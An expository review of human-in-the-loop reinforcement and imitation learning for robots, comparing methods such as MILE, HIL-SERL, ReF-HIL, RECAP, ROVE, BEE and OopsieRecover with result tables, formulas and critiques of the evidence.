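On the real car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in half as many steps as the method that learned from the timing of interventions, and it kept slightly further from obstacles. But learning from timing made the final driving smoother, reducing jerkiness by 38 per cent. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from sudden recoveries and swerved even when it didn't need to. The timing method avoided this by also learning from the stretches where the person didn't intervene.

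This small experiment used a single corner, and the learner had only five numbers to adjust, such as the weight it gave to its distance from obstacles. But it shows that results for learning speed and driving quality can differ, even on the same car.

Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a simulated teacher intervened, and got the best results from a moderate setting. An eager teacher used up many expert steps and kept the learner from reaching a wide range of states, while a passive one gave too little feedback. This need not contradict Pronovost and colleagues' claim that a stricter teacher is more informative, because their measure describes which policies would remain if the learner knew exactly when the teacher would intervene. Spencer and colleagues tested what a learner could find out in only 200 steps, and a strict teacher may prevent it from seeing most of the states it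 needs to learn about.

### MILE: predicting when a person will intervene

MILE also uses both timing and actions, but it replaces fixed labels with Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for the probability that a person steps in. The robot doesn't know the action values in that formula, so MILE estimates them from its policy. It assumes that a good teacher chooses valuable actions more often, which gives

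value of a − value of a′ = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s).

Suppose the policy gives steering left a probability of 0.6 and going straight a probability of 0.1, and the teacher expects the car to go straight. The difference in value is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1, or about 1.8. If the effort of intervening is 1, the model predicts that a teacher who would steer left has a 79 per cent chance of taking over. If teachers rarely take over in that situation, the prediction is wrong, and training reduces the policy's preference for steering left or changes the estimate of what the teacher expected.

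MILE trains on two equally weighted losses. One measures how well the model predicts whether the teacher will intervene, and the other measures how well the policy reproduces the teacher's actions. A second neural network, used only during training, estimates what the teacher expects the robot to do.

In MILE's simulated tests, RLIF matched MILE at inserting a peg but was unreliable in the other tasks. Korkmaz and Bıyık think RLIF had too little data. MILE trained on 15 attempts, and the other methods continued until they had the same number of interventions. In its own paper's simulations, RLIF trained over 100 rounds of five attempts. The timing of interventions may therefore be enough to learn from, but a learner that ignores the teacher's actions probably needs many more attempts.

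A person taught MILE to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole with a real robot arm. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. HG-DAgger and two methods that weight human and robot actions differently hardly improved, and RLIF wasn't tested.

Korkmaz and Bıyık didn't train MILE with only one of its losses, so their results don't show how much each loss contributes. The comparison with HG-DAgger suggests that using the timing of interventions helps, but MILE's advantage shrank in one simulated task when the copying methods also had expert demonstrations.

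MILE also tested whether real people intervene as its model predicts. Ten people supervised the arm in the block task and controlled it for about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Always predicting "no intervention" would therefore be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. MILE's model did better than both this baseline and a neural network trained on interventions from earlier rounds. This partly answers the concern that MILE's simulated teachers followed the same formula as its learner, although all the human data came from a single task.

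MILE's model still uses only the current moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may wait to see whether a robot fails in a way they can recover from before they take over. MILE would then treat the wait as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough, even though the person had already seen the problem.

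## Success labels plus corrections on real robots: HIL-SERL

RLIF rewards a learner only for avoiding interventions, so the learner has no reason to finish its task unless the teacher objects to delay. HIL-SERL adds a success label to give it one. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded robot arms only for completing a task and had a person correct them along the way. Jianlan Luo also led the work on RLIF. HIL-SERL extends an earlier system, SERL, which used demonstrations and success labels but no corrections.

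### The training loop

1. An operator moves the arm through the task with a 3D mouse and clicks a button when it is complete. In about five minutes this produces 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trains on them and then labels success automatically, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The system stores these steps in a demonstration buffer.
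3. The learner takes control, choosing ten actions a second from camera images and readings such as the gripper's speed and the force on it. The operator watches and can take over at any step with the mouse.
4. Every step goes into a second store, the RL buffer. The steps that the operator controlled also go into the demonstration buffer.
5. A separate process trains the networks while the arm works. It draws half of each batch from each buffer and regularly sends the arm an updated policy.

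Equal sampling keeps the human data from becoming a small share of the training data as the learner's own attempts accumulate. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the RL buffer 30,000, training uses each demonstration-buffer step about ten times as often as a step the learner took by itself.

The learning is off-policy. It moves the value Q(s, a) of each stored action towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

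where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ an action that the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher values, with a bonus for variety that keeps it exploring.

HIL-SERL treats a correction as extra experience that training uses often, and the correction's actions gain value only if they lead towards success. Unlike CEILing and HG-DAgger, it never trains the policy to copy a correction. It also doesn't penalize the action the operator overrode, as PVP does, or the last action before a takeover, as RLIF does.

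### Results on the physical tasks

Luo, Xu and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for robots, such as fitting memory cards into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. They tested each trained policy 100 times without help, and it succeeded every time. The table compares some of these results with those of a policy trained by imitation.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success | Imitation time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
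|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit top panel of shelf | 1 | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
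| Flip object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took six. Across all the tasks, HIL-SERL's success rate was about twice imitation's 49.7 per cent, and it completed them 1.8 times faster on average. The memory-card policy learned from 32,000 steps, slightly fewer than PVP needed to learn simulated driving.

In most tasks, HG-DAgger trained the imitation policy, using the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of interventions. Takeovers were impractical for the pan and the Jenga tower, so the comparison there is with a policy trained only to copy demonstrations, 200 for the pan and 50 for Jenga. HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task without corrections, from 30 demonstrations and a person's verdict at the end of each attempt.

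A hundred successes in a hundred trials is strong evidence of reliability, but still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. That rate may be acceptable for assembling shelves, but not for a machine that could injure someone each time it fails.

The operators took over often at first, sometimes for long stretches, and later only for brief corrections. The intervention rate fell to zero by the end of training, while HG-DAgger's rate didn't fall consistently. The operators decided when to step in and were instructed to do so less as the policy improved, so the falling rate is weaker evidence of progress than the tests without human intervention.

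### What each signal contributes

A learner cannot learn from success labels until it has succeeded at least once. Corrections bring the arm into states from which it can succeed, and the labels then allow the learner to find better ways to succeed than the operator showed it. Results on three tasks give some evidence for both parts of this explanation.

| Success rate | Memory card | Car dashboard | Pan |
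|---|---|---|---|
| Success labels only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success labels and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Human data only, learned by imitation | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row supports the first half. Without corrections, the dashboard policy never succeeded, even with ten times the usual number of demonstrations. The demonstrations probably showed little about how to free a panel that the learner had jammed against its slots. The pan task shows that corrections aren't always necessary.

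Other laboratories have found the same thing. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SERL failed all 20 tests on each of six insertion tasks, while HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 91 per cent. Luo, Xu and colleagues didn't test HIL-SERL with corrections but no demonstrations, so it isn't known whether corrections would be enough on their own.

The comparison with imitation in the third row is the evidence for the second half. HG-DAgger had corrections for the memory card and dashboard tasks but no success label, and it did much worse. However, HG-DAgger cannot use a success label, so the comparison changes the learning method as well as the information.

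The learner becomes faster than the people it learned from because the discount factor γ makes earlier success worth more. In the memory-card task γ is 0.97, so a success 4.8 seconds away is worth 0.97⁴⁸, or about 0.23, while one 8.3 seconds away is worth about 0.08. The learner therefore gains by dropping the operator's pauses and detours, which a policy trained to copy the operator would reproduce.

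Luo, Xu and colleagues also found that the learner's paths during training formed a funnel towards the memory slot, while HG-DAgger's paths were more spread out. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action made a large difference to its estimated value, so the value function had learned which movements mattered. The learner also found its own ways to recover. When somebody forced the gripper open during a test, the arm picked the part up again and carried on.

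### What protects the hardware

People react too slowly to prevent every collision, so in tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL relies on a low-level controller that limits force. The learner only sets a target position for the gripper, and the controller pulls the gripper towards it like a damped spring, recalculating the force 1,000 times a second.

If the learner picks a target deep inside the table, an ordinary spring would press very hard. A softer spring would be gentler but less accurate. HIL-SERL instead limits the gap between the gripper and its target to a maximum Δ, which limits the force from the spring and damper to

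kₚ × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f,

where kₚ is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the number of updates per second. The second term is a worst case, in which the gap swings from one extreme to the other in a single update. Suppose the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the target is 10 centimetres inside the table. The spring would press with 200 newtons, but with a limit of 1 centimetre it presses with only 20.

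This protection works whatever kind of feedback the operator gives, and even if they look away. It doesn't cover the pan and Jenga tasks, where the learner commands forces directly. It also can't stop the arm from dropping something or gently pushing a part into the wrong place, so the operator still has to intervene before the arm reaches a state it can't recover from.

The paper's main evidence that training was gentle is that the computer booted after the robot assembled its motherboard. The paper reports no count of collisions or broken parts, and no comparison with training under the same controller without a person. HIL-SERL therefore shows that people can train a robot this way without obvious damage, but not how much of the safety comes from corrections.

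### Mixed results in other laboratories

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, SiLRI and their own method, ReF-HIL, on five new tasks. Each learner started from the same 20 demonstrations and was then tested 60 times without help.

| Success rate | Push T-shaped block | Unscrew cap | Fit gear | Insert plug | Route two cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 86.7% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
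| HIL-SERL | 16.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SiLRI | 55.0% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ReF-HIL | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

HIL-SERL came last or joint last in all five tasks and did worse than imitation in each, the reverse of the original result. But other groups have had much more success with it. Besides the 91 per cent in *Semantics-to-Contact*, it averaged 81 per cent on five tasks in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In *Res-HIL* (2026), it reached about the same success rate as the paper's own method, but took longer.

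Training time may explain part of the difference. ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success in 18 to 63 minutes, and if the other methods trained for no more than about an hour, HIL-SERL may have stopped before it had learned much. HIL-SERL must learn accurate values before it behaves usefully, whereas copying gives useful behaviour almost at once.

How the operators intervened may matter too. In the ReF-HIL experiments, an operator could either make a brief correction or keep control until the task was complete. HIL-SERL's developers advise against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the learned values and make training unstable. If the operators intervened in the same way for every method, HIL-SERL's results would have suffered most. Luo, Wang and colleagues also adapted the software to their own robot, and the spread they report is between batches of tests,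 not between training runs. Their results show that HIL-SERL can fail badly when other people use it, but they probably don't show how well it usually works.

Even a well-trained HIL-SERL policy may fail when its surroundings change. When Qiao and colleagues changed the tablecloth or the lighting and moved the target, average success fell from 91 per cent to zero in three of the four new settings and to 9 per cent in the fourth. Their own method, which trains on images with altered backgrounds and uses a vision-language model to find the target, achieved 69 to 84 per cent in the new settings. An operator can only correct mistakes that occur during training, so corrections given under one kind of lighting may be little help under another.

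### Why values can fail near human actions

The paper attributes the poor results to HIL-SERL placing too low a value on the operator's actions. This may happen because the update formula values each action as if the current policy takes over afterwards. Suppose the operator lifts a plug and starts to line it up with the socket. If the policy would drop the plug at the next step, even a perfect human action gets a low value. The reward also comes only at the end, so in a task of 60 steps its effect has to pass back through 60 updates before it raises the value of the first action. Until then, the values do little to keep the policy close to the operator's actions.

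ReF-HIL tries to fix this with a second learner that trains only on successful human experience and on attempts that a person marked as beyond recovery. It provides a reference action for each state and an estimate I of that action's value. If the main learner's estimate B is lower, the system adds the penalty

(I − B)²

to the training loss, and otherwise adds nothing. With I = 0.6, an estimate of 0.2 costs 0.16, but an estimate of 0.8 costs nothing, since the learner may have found something better.

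ReF-HIL also uses when operators intervene and which actions they reject, ranking up to ten of the learner's actions before each takeover below the reference action. Finally, it keeps the policy close to human behaviour with what the paper calls a fence. Inside the fence, the policy can choose the highest-value action with no penalty for differing from the operator. Outside it, the system replaces the learned value with a lower one that falls as the action gets further from the reference action.

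Luo, Wang and colleagues tested their explanation on a successful 57-step run of the cable task. After five minutes of training, ReF-HIL's value estimates were off by 0.136 on average. In a version without the second learner's guidance, they were off by 0.648, mostly because the values for the early steps were far too low. That version also ended with a success rate of 46.7 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for ReF-HIL. These results support the explanation, but they don't prove that HIL-SERL failed for the same reason, because the test used a reduced version of ReF-HIL.

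Another experiment supports the idea that copying holds a learner back. With a penalty for differing from the reference action inside the fence, success in the cable task after about 70 minutes was 45 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without the penalty. Each figure comes from a single training run. The fence can also be too strict, since removing it raised success with the gear from 95 to 100 per cent.

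Values can also be too high. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing methods treat every step of a successful attempt alike, even if a person rescued it. If the arm jams a plug against the rim and the operator frees it and pushes it in, these methods can value the jamming as a step towards success. This resembles the takeover-seeking loophole in HACO. The paper's method identifies the poor steps before a rescue and reduces their credit.

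SiLRI leaves more room for copying. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes it as maximising reward while limiting how far the policy can stray from the operator in each state:

distance from the operator's average action ≤ κ × spread of the operator's actions,

where κ is a constant. If the operator's corrections near a socket vary by half a millimetre, the learner must follow them closely. If they vary by a centimetre in open space, the learner has more freedom. A separate weight for each state, which the system also learns, grows where the policy breaks the limit and shrinks where it doesn't.

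*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that SiLRI learned at least 50 per cent faster than HIL-SERL on nine real tasks. SiLRI also beat HIL-SERL on three of the five ReF-HIL tasks, and neither method solved the other two. However, if an operator makes the same mistake every time, SiLRI would set a narrow limit around the wrong action.

### The cost of constant supervision

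HIL-SERL needs an operator at the controls throughout training. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, operators controlled 34.3 per cent of all steps, and nearly half in one of the five tasks. The researchers' method, UniIntervene, adds automatic interventions to HIL-SERL. It reduced the human share to 14.6 per cent and raised average success from 81 to 88 per cent. Operators also have to watch the steps they don't control, so their workload is greater than their share of steps.

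AutoSERL tries to do without the operator's corrections altogether. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with rules based on a single demonstration:

- If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, and the nearest point on that section lies ahead, a motion planner steers the gripper back to it.
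- If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
- Once the learner completes the task with fewer than ten automatic interventions, the system switches them off for the rest of training.

The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL trained before they succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests. SERL and HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations. The last column shows how often SERL succeeded after training for as long as AutoSERL.

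| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert USB plug | 6 min | 8 min | 20/50 |
| Insert power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0/50 |
| Hang up clothes hanger | 48 min | 33 min | 0/50 |
| Hang up correction tape | 60 min | 25 min | 6/50 |
| Hang up spoon | 70 min | 35 min | 0/50 |
| Open drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0/50 |

The automatic corrections worked at least as well as a person's in five of the six tasks. SERL's results add to the evidence that success labels and demonstrations are often not enough without corrections. AutoSERL learned to insert the power plug from a single demonstration of 99 steps, and then did it in 54.

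But each task always started from the same position, which makes a single demonstration far more useful. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the power plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres in each direction. AutoSERL still did better than SERL, but the test didn't include HIL-SERL. AutoSERL removes the human corrections, but a person still labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

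The rules can also make learning worse. Without the second rule, AutoSERL learned less well than SERL, because the first rule sometimes steered the arm into positions where it got stuck. When the researchers never switched off the interventions in the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, which they attribute partly to the learner relying on outside help. They report no collision counts. The demonstrated path keeps clear of obstacles, but the system can't detect a danger that the demonstrator didn't anticipate.

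Another option is to ask the human teacher for help less often. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) proposes SPARQ, which asks for help when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The teacher's action then replaces the learner's. SPARQ can make only a limited number of requests and must wait for a while after each one.

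Muraleedharan and Anamika tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. With no help, the learner succeeded 61 per cent of the time. With SPARQ it always succeeded, using 13.2 per cent of the budget, while a learner that asked at every opportunity used 26.6 per cent. But a learner that asked at random also always succeeded, and it used 12.6 per cent. The reduction therefore came from asking less often, and the experiment gives no reason to think stalled progress is a better time to ask than any other. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for the timing to matter, and expect a larger advantage in harder tasks.

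Stalled progress is also a poor warning of danger. An arm that is about to hit someone may be making good progress towards the cube, so SPARQ would not trigger a request for help.

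## Corrections in the training of large pretrained robot models

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for every task. Several robotics companies instead start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", to robot actions. Its developers pretrain it on recordings from many robots and tasks, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task they want. By the time a person starts correcting the model, it can often do much of the task, so the corrections have to fix its mistakes without making it worse at what it already does well.

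### RECAP: labelling good and bad actions in words

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe RECAP, the method that the company Physical Intelligence used to train its VLA π∗0.6. The model has nearly five billion parameters and first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of a particular task, it improves as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over to correct mistakes. People label every attempt as a success or a failure.
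2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts carry a large extra penalty, so states that often lead to failure get low values.
3. The system checks whether each action brought the robot closer to success than the value function predicted.
4. If it did well enough, the system adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model then trains to reproduce the action.
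5. When the robot is working, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

The check in the third step covers the next 50 steps, or one second:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − 50.

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 500 steps. If it predicts 430 one second (50 steps) later, the robot has gained 20 steps. If the robot fumbles a sleeve and the prediction is 480 instead, it has lost 30. The researchers generally set the threshold for this gain or loss so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive.

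CEILing drops bad actions from training, but RECAP keeps them under a different label, so the model can learn how good and bad actions differ. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of using the value function, one of which gives bad actions very little weight. With the same training data, the robot folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour under either alternative than under RECAP.

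RECAP makes an exception to its labelling rule for corrections, marking every corrective action as positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. But they point out that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections, and that corrections don't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own labelled attempts to refine the details.

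The robot had two arms with simple grippers. The table compares the final model with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it measures both speed and reliability.

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | none | throughput up by 50% |
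| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 414 | 429 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | throughput doubled after an initial fall |

The final model succeeded in roughly 90 per cent or more of its attempts at every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. It also made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

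The study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed, because Amin and colleagues didn't train the same task with and without them. The T-shirt task shows that success labels alone can improve a VLA, but the model was already reliable at that task and mainly needed to get faster. They left corrections out of that task because the model had become almost as fast as the experts, which made it hard to correct.

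In another experiment, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often got this wrong. After two rounds of training, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result therefore can't show that success labels alone were enough.

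### ROVE: hesitant takeovers on a humanoid robot

RECAP assumes that every correction is good, which is less plausible when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes takeovers on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands and 50 controls. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible before taking control.

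The match is never exact and the operator can't feel what the robot is touching, so even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing to fumble with the object. RECAP's rule would count all these movements as good examples. ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, when the operator is getting used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, when the task starts to progress again.

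Like RECAP, ROVE trains a value function to predict the remaining steps. It also applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, the same as for a failed attempt, so that a later rescue doesn't raise the estimated value of the robot's mistakes. After that point, ROVE uses the value function to select which of the operator's actions are worth copying. The VLA trains on all of them, but ROVE marks only the 30 per cent of actions with the highest advantage as positive.

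ROVE also makes its value estimates optimistic. It weights the prediction error by 0.7 when an outcome is better than predicted and by 0.3 when it is worse. If half of the recoveries from a position take 100 steps and half take 300, the ordinary average is 200 steps, but ROVE predicts 160. A slow recovery is then more likely to count as worse than expected, so the robot learns less from a clumsy operator's delays.

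The value function also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the task with their own hands, half of them unsuccessful. It can use these videos because it evaluates only the situation in the image, and a half-erased whiteboard shows the same progress whether a person or a robot is erasing it. *ROVE* shows that the videos improved the value estimates for one recorded attempt, but doesn't test whether the videos affect the success rate.

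Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread into a toaster. These rates come from 20 trials for the whiteboard and 30 for the toaster, so the robot succeeded seven and nine more times, respectively. Training started with about 220 demonstrations per task and added 232 episodes for the whiteboard and 270 for the toaster.

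When the researchers trained the VLA to copy the interventions with HG-DAgger, it did worse on both tasks than the model trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated, as the operators had. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than the researchers' own version of RECAP. That comparison is fairly favorable to RECAP because both methods used the same robot data and ROVE's division into stages. But the two methods differed both in how they trained their value functions and in how they labelled corrections, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

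Another whiteboard test varied when the penalty applied. Moving it from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover reduced success from 65 to 50 per cent. Both versions looked 50 steps ahead when judging an action, while the standard version looks 16 steps ahead and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Each version had only 20 trials, so a 15-point difference is three successes. The direction of the results supports the idea that the start of a takeover is a poor example to learn from, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

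### BEE: following corrections where they are consistent

ROVE separates good and bad moments within a takeover, but even a single movement can be reliable in some parts and not in others. An operator plugging in a phone charger may always move one joint of the arm the same way, while the position of another hardly matters. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to decide how closely the robot should follow each part of a correction.

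BEE leaves the VLA unchanged. The VLA proposes an action, and a small policy network adjusts it. Another network, the Correction Model, sees the same proposal and predicts both how a person would correct it and how much such corrections vary for each control. The policy then looks for actions that lead to success, subject to the limit

average over all controls of [(policy's action − predicted human action) / σ]² ≤ 0.3,

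where σ is the predicted spread of the human corrections for that control. Suppose σ is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another. If the policy differs from the predicted human action by 0.1 on both, the first joint contributes 1 to the sum and the second only 0.11. In the phone-charging task, the actual spread varied about threefold between joints, so the same difference would count about nine times as much for the most consistent joint as for the most variable. SiLRI, by contrast, applies a single limit to all the controls in a given state.

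The spread measures how consistent the corrections are, which isn't quite the same as agreement between people. Zhao and colleagues leave testing with several operators to future work. If the corrections consistently repeat a mistake, BEE, like SiLRI, would keep the policy close to that mistake. The predicted spread is also less reliable in situations where people have given few corrections.

The main experiment compared BEE with two other methods that leave the VLA unchanged. RL Token (RLT) also learns from corrections, but it stores the human's action in place of the VLA's proposal, so it can't learn how the two differ. DSRL uses no corrections and instead learns to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions. For each real task, every method had 90 episodes on the robot. BEE and RLT used about 20 of them to collect human corrections before online training began.

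| Success rate | Insert phone charger | Hang up snack | Align cloth | Place bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA before online training | 90.0% | 0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

Each success rate comes from 60 trials. Without the simulated task, the averages are about 92 per cent for BEE, 51 for RLT and 46 for DSRL, so that task doesn't explain BEE's lead. But the charger and cloth results cover only the final, most delicate phase of each task, and the repeated tests measure variation between rounds of testing, not between training runs.

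BEE's operators controlled 12.2 per cent of the online training steps with the charger, 17.0 per cent with the snack and 65.3 per cent with the cloth. RLT's operators controlled a larger share with all three. RLT had no public code, so Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version. With about three times as much online data, that version reached 96.7 per cent on the charger, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster.

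DAgger, which copies the corrections, again made a good model worse, reducing its success rate on the charger task from 90 to 63.3 per cent. HIL-SERL and SiLRI never succeeded at the snack or bowl task, but this is weak evidence about how they use corrections. They trained new policies instead of building on the VLA, and 90 episodes or fewer were far too few for tasks of this length.

Removing parts of BEE showed that the separate limits mattered most when the VLA started out badly. With one limit for all the controls, the robot did just as well with the charger but much worse with the snack. Using the raw corrections as targets also led to poor results with the snack. The worst version predicted human corrections without the VLA's proposal as an input, so it could confuse variation in the VLA's behaviour with inconsistency in the operator's.

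### OHP-RL: treating a takeover as a preference

A takeover also shows that the operator preferred one action to another. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this preference to guide a robot arm that also learns from a success reward. The learner is a small network with a pretrained image encoder, not a VLA, but it also has to learn from imperfect takeovers.

For each step of a takeover, OHP-RL stores the human's action and the action the learner proposed. It then trains the policy to reduce

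β(s) × (distance to the human's action − distance to the rejected action),

where both distances start from the learner's current action. Suppose the learner proposed driving straight on and the person steered four degrees left. If the learner now steers one degree left, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. At four degrees left it is 0 − 4 = −4, and beyond that it stays at −4. With a single control, then, the comparison pushes the learner at least as far as the human went, and the success reward determines whether it should go further. This is similar to the cone-shaped sets in *From Action Labels to Sets*.

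The gate β(s), between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the preference counts in each state. Its target in states where a person intervened is

1 / (1 + exp(value of learner's current action − value of human's action)).

If the human's action is worth 0.8 and the learner's is worth 0.3, the target is about 0.62. Once the learner's action is equally good, the target falls to 0.5. A second training loss pulls the gate towards 0 in states that the learner handled without help, so the preference has less influence there.

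Mo and colleagues tested the method on three real tasks. The table shows success without human help after training.

| Success rate | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL's clearest lead was with the ball, but with the sandbag it led SiLRI by only two percentage points. Every percentage is an even number, which would fit 50 trials per task, but Mo and colleagues don't report how many they ran. They adapted PVP to tasks with a success reward, so the PVP results may not reflect the original version's performance.

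Some tests with the bell help to separate the effects of the two signals. When the policy learned from human preferences but not directly from the success reward, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the full method. A fixed gate of 0.5 gave 76 per cent, although the learned gate also averaged about 0.5, so it mattered where the gate was high. The learned gate was highest just above the bell, where the arm has to come straight down to avoid hitting the side and tipping the bell over.

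The test most relevant to safety used less precise interventions. In the main sandbag experiment, the operator moved the arm close to a good path, while in a second version the operator only moved it away from danger. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent in the second version, and OHP-RL's fell from 68 to 52 per cent. OHP-RL could therefore still learn from takeovers intended only to avoid an accident, though it learned more when the operator also showed it how to do the task.

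### OopsieRecover: saying what was wrong

The actions in a takeover don't show why the person intervened. An operator who lifts a mug over the edge of a coffee machine might be trying to avoid a collision, keep the mug upright or reach a better position for putting it down. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the operator also describes the correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", and assigns it to a type.

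OopsieRecover uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to turn this information into a short program:

1. The model reads the description and identifies the relevant objects or parts in the camera images. The system tracks their positions in three dimensions.
2. The model writes a condition for when the correction applies and a cost that measures how badly the robot is violating it. For the mug, the condition might be that it is near the plate, and the cost might be the angle at which it tilts.
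3. The system sets an alarm threshold at the lowest cost recorded just before an operator took over.
4. It checks the program against every correction of the same type. The cost must be higher before each takeover than during it. If this check fails, the model revises the program.
5. During later attempts, the alarm starts a search for a better action. The VLA suggests several short movements, the system predicts their effects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

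This leaves the VLA unchanged and uses all three parts of an intervention. The timing sets the alarm, the robot's behaviour beforehand shows what to avoid, and the operator's actions show what counts as an improvement. The description indicates which features of the scene mattered, so that the correction can apply to different objects and rooms.

In simulation, Bahety and colleagues used five to eight corrections for each of three kitchen tasks. A version of HG-DAgger trained on the same corrections improved success by 40 per cent when the scene stayed the same, but not when the objects moved or the kitchen changed. OopsieRecover also worked in the new scenes. On a real robot arm, with three to six corrections for each of three tasks and 20 trials at each level of difficulty, it completed 61.0 per cent of the stages on average, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. However,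 OopsieRecover's lead over the unmodified VLA wasn't statistically significant when only the positions of the objects changed.

OopsieRecover succeeded with the coffee mug in 84 per cent of 25 simulated test scenes after eight corrections, compared with 28 per cent for HG-DAgger. According to the paper's text, HG-DAgger received the same number of corrections, but according to the chart's caption it received three times as many.

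None of these experiments measures how much the description adds, because the researchers didn't test OopsieRecover without it. HG-DAgger used the corrections without descriptions, but it learned in a different way. Another method, VLS, used a description of the task without corrections and also did poorly in the new scenes. These results are consistent with descriptions and corrections working better together, but OopsieRecover's advantage could also come from using three-dimensional positions or searching among several possible movements.

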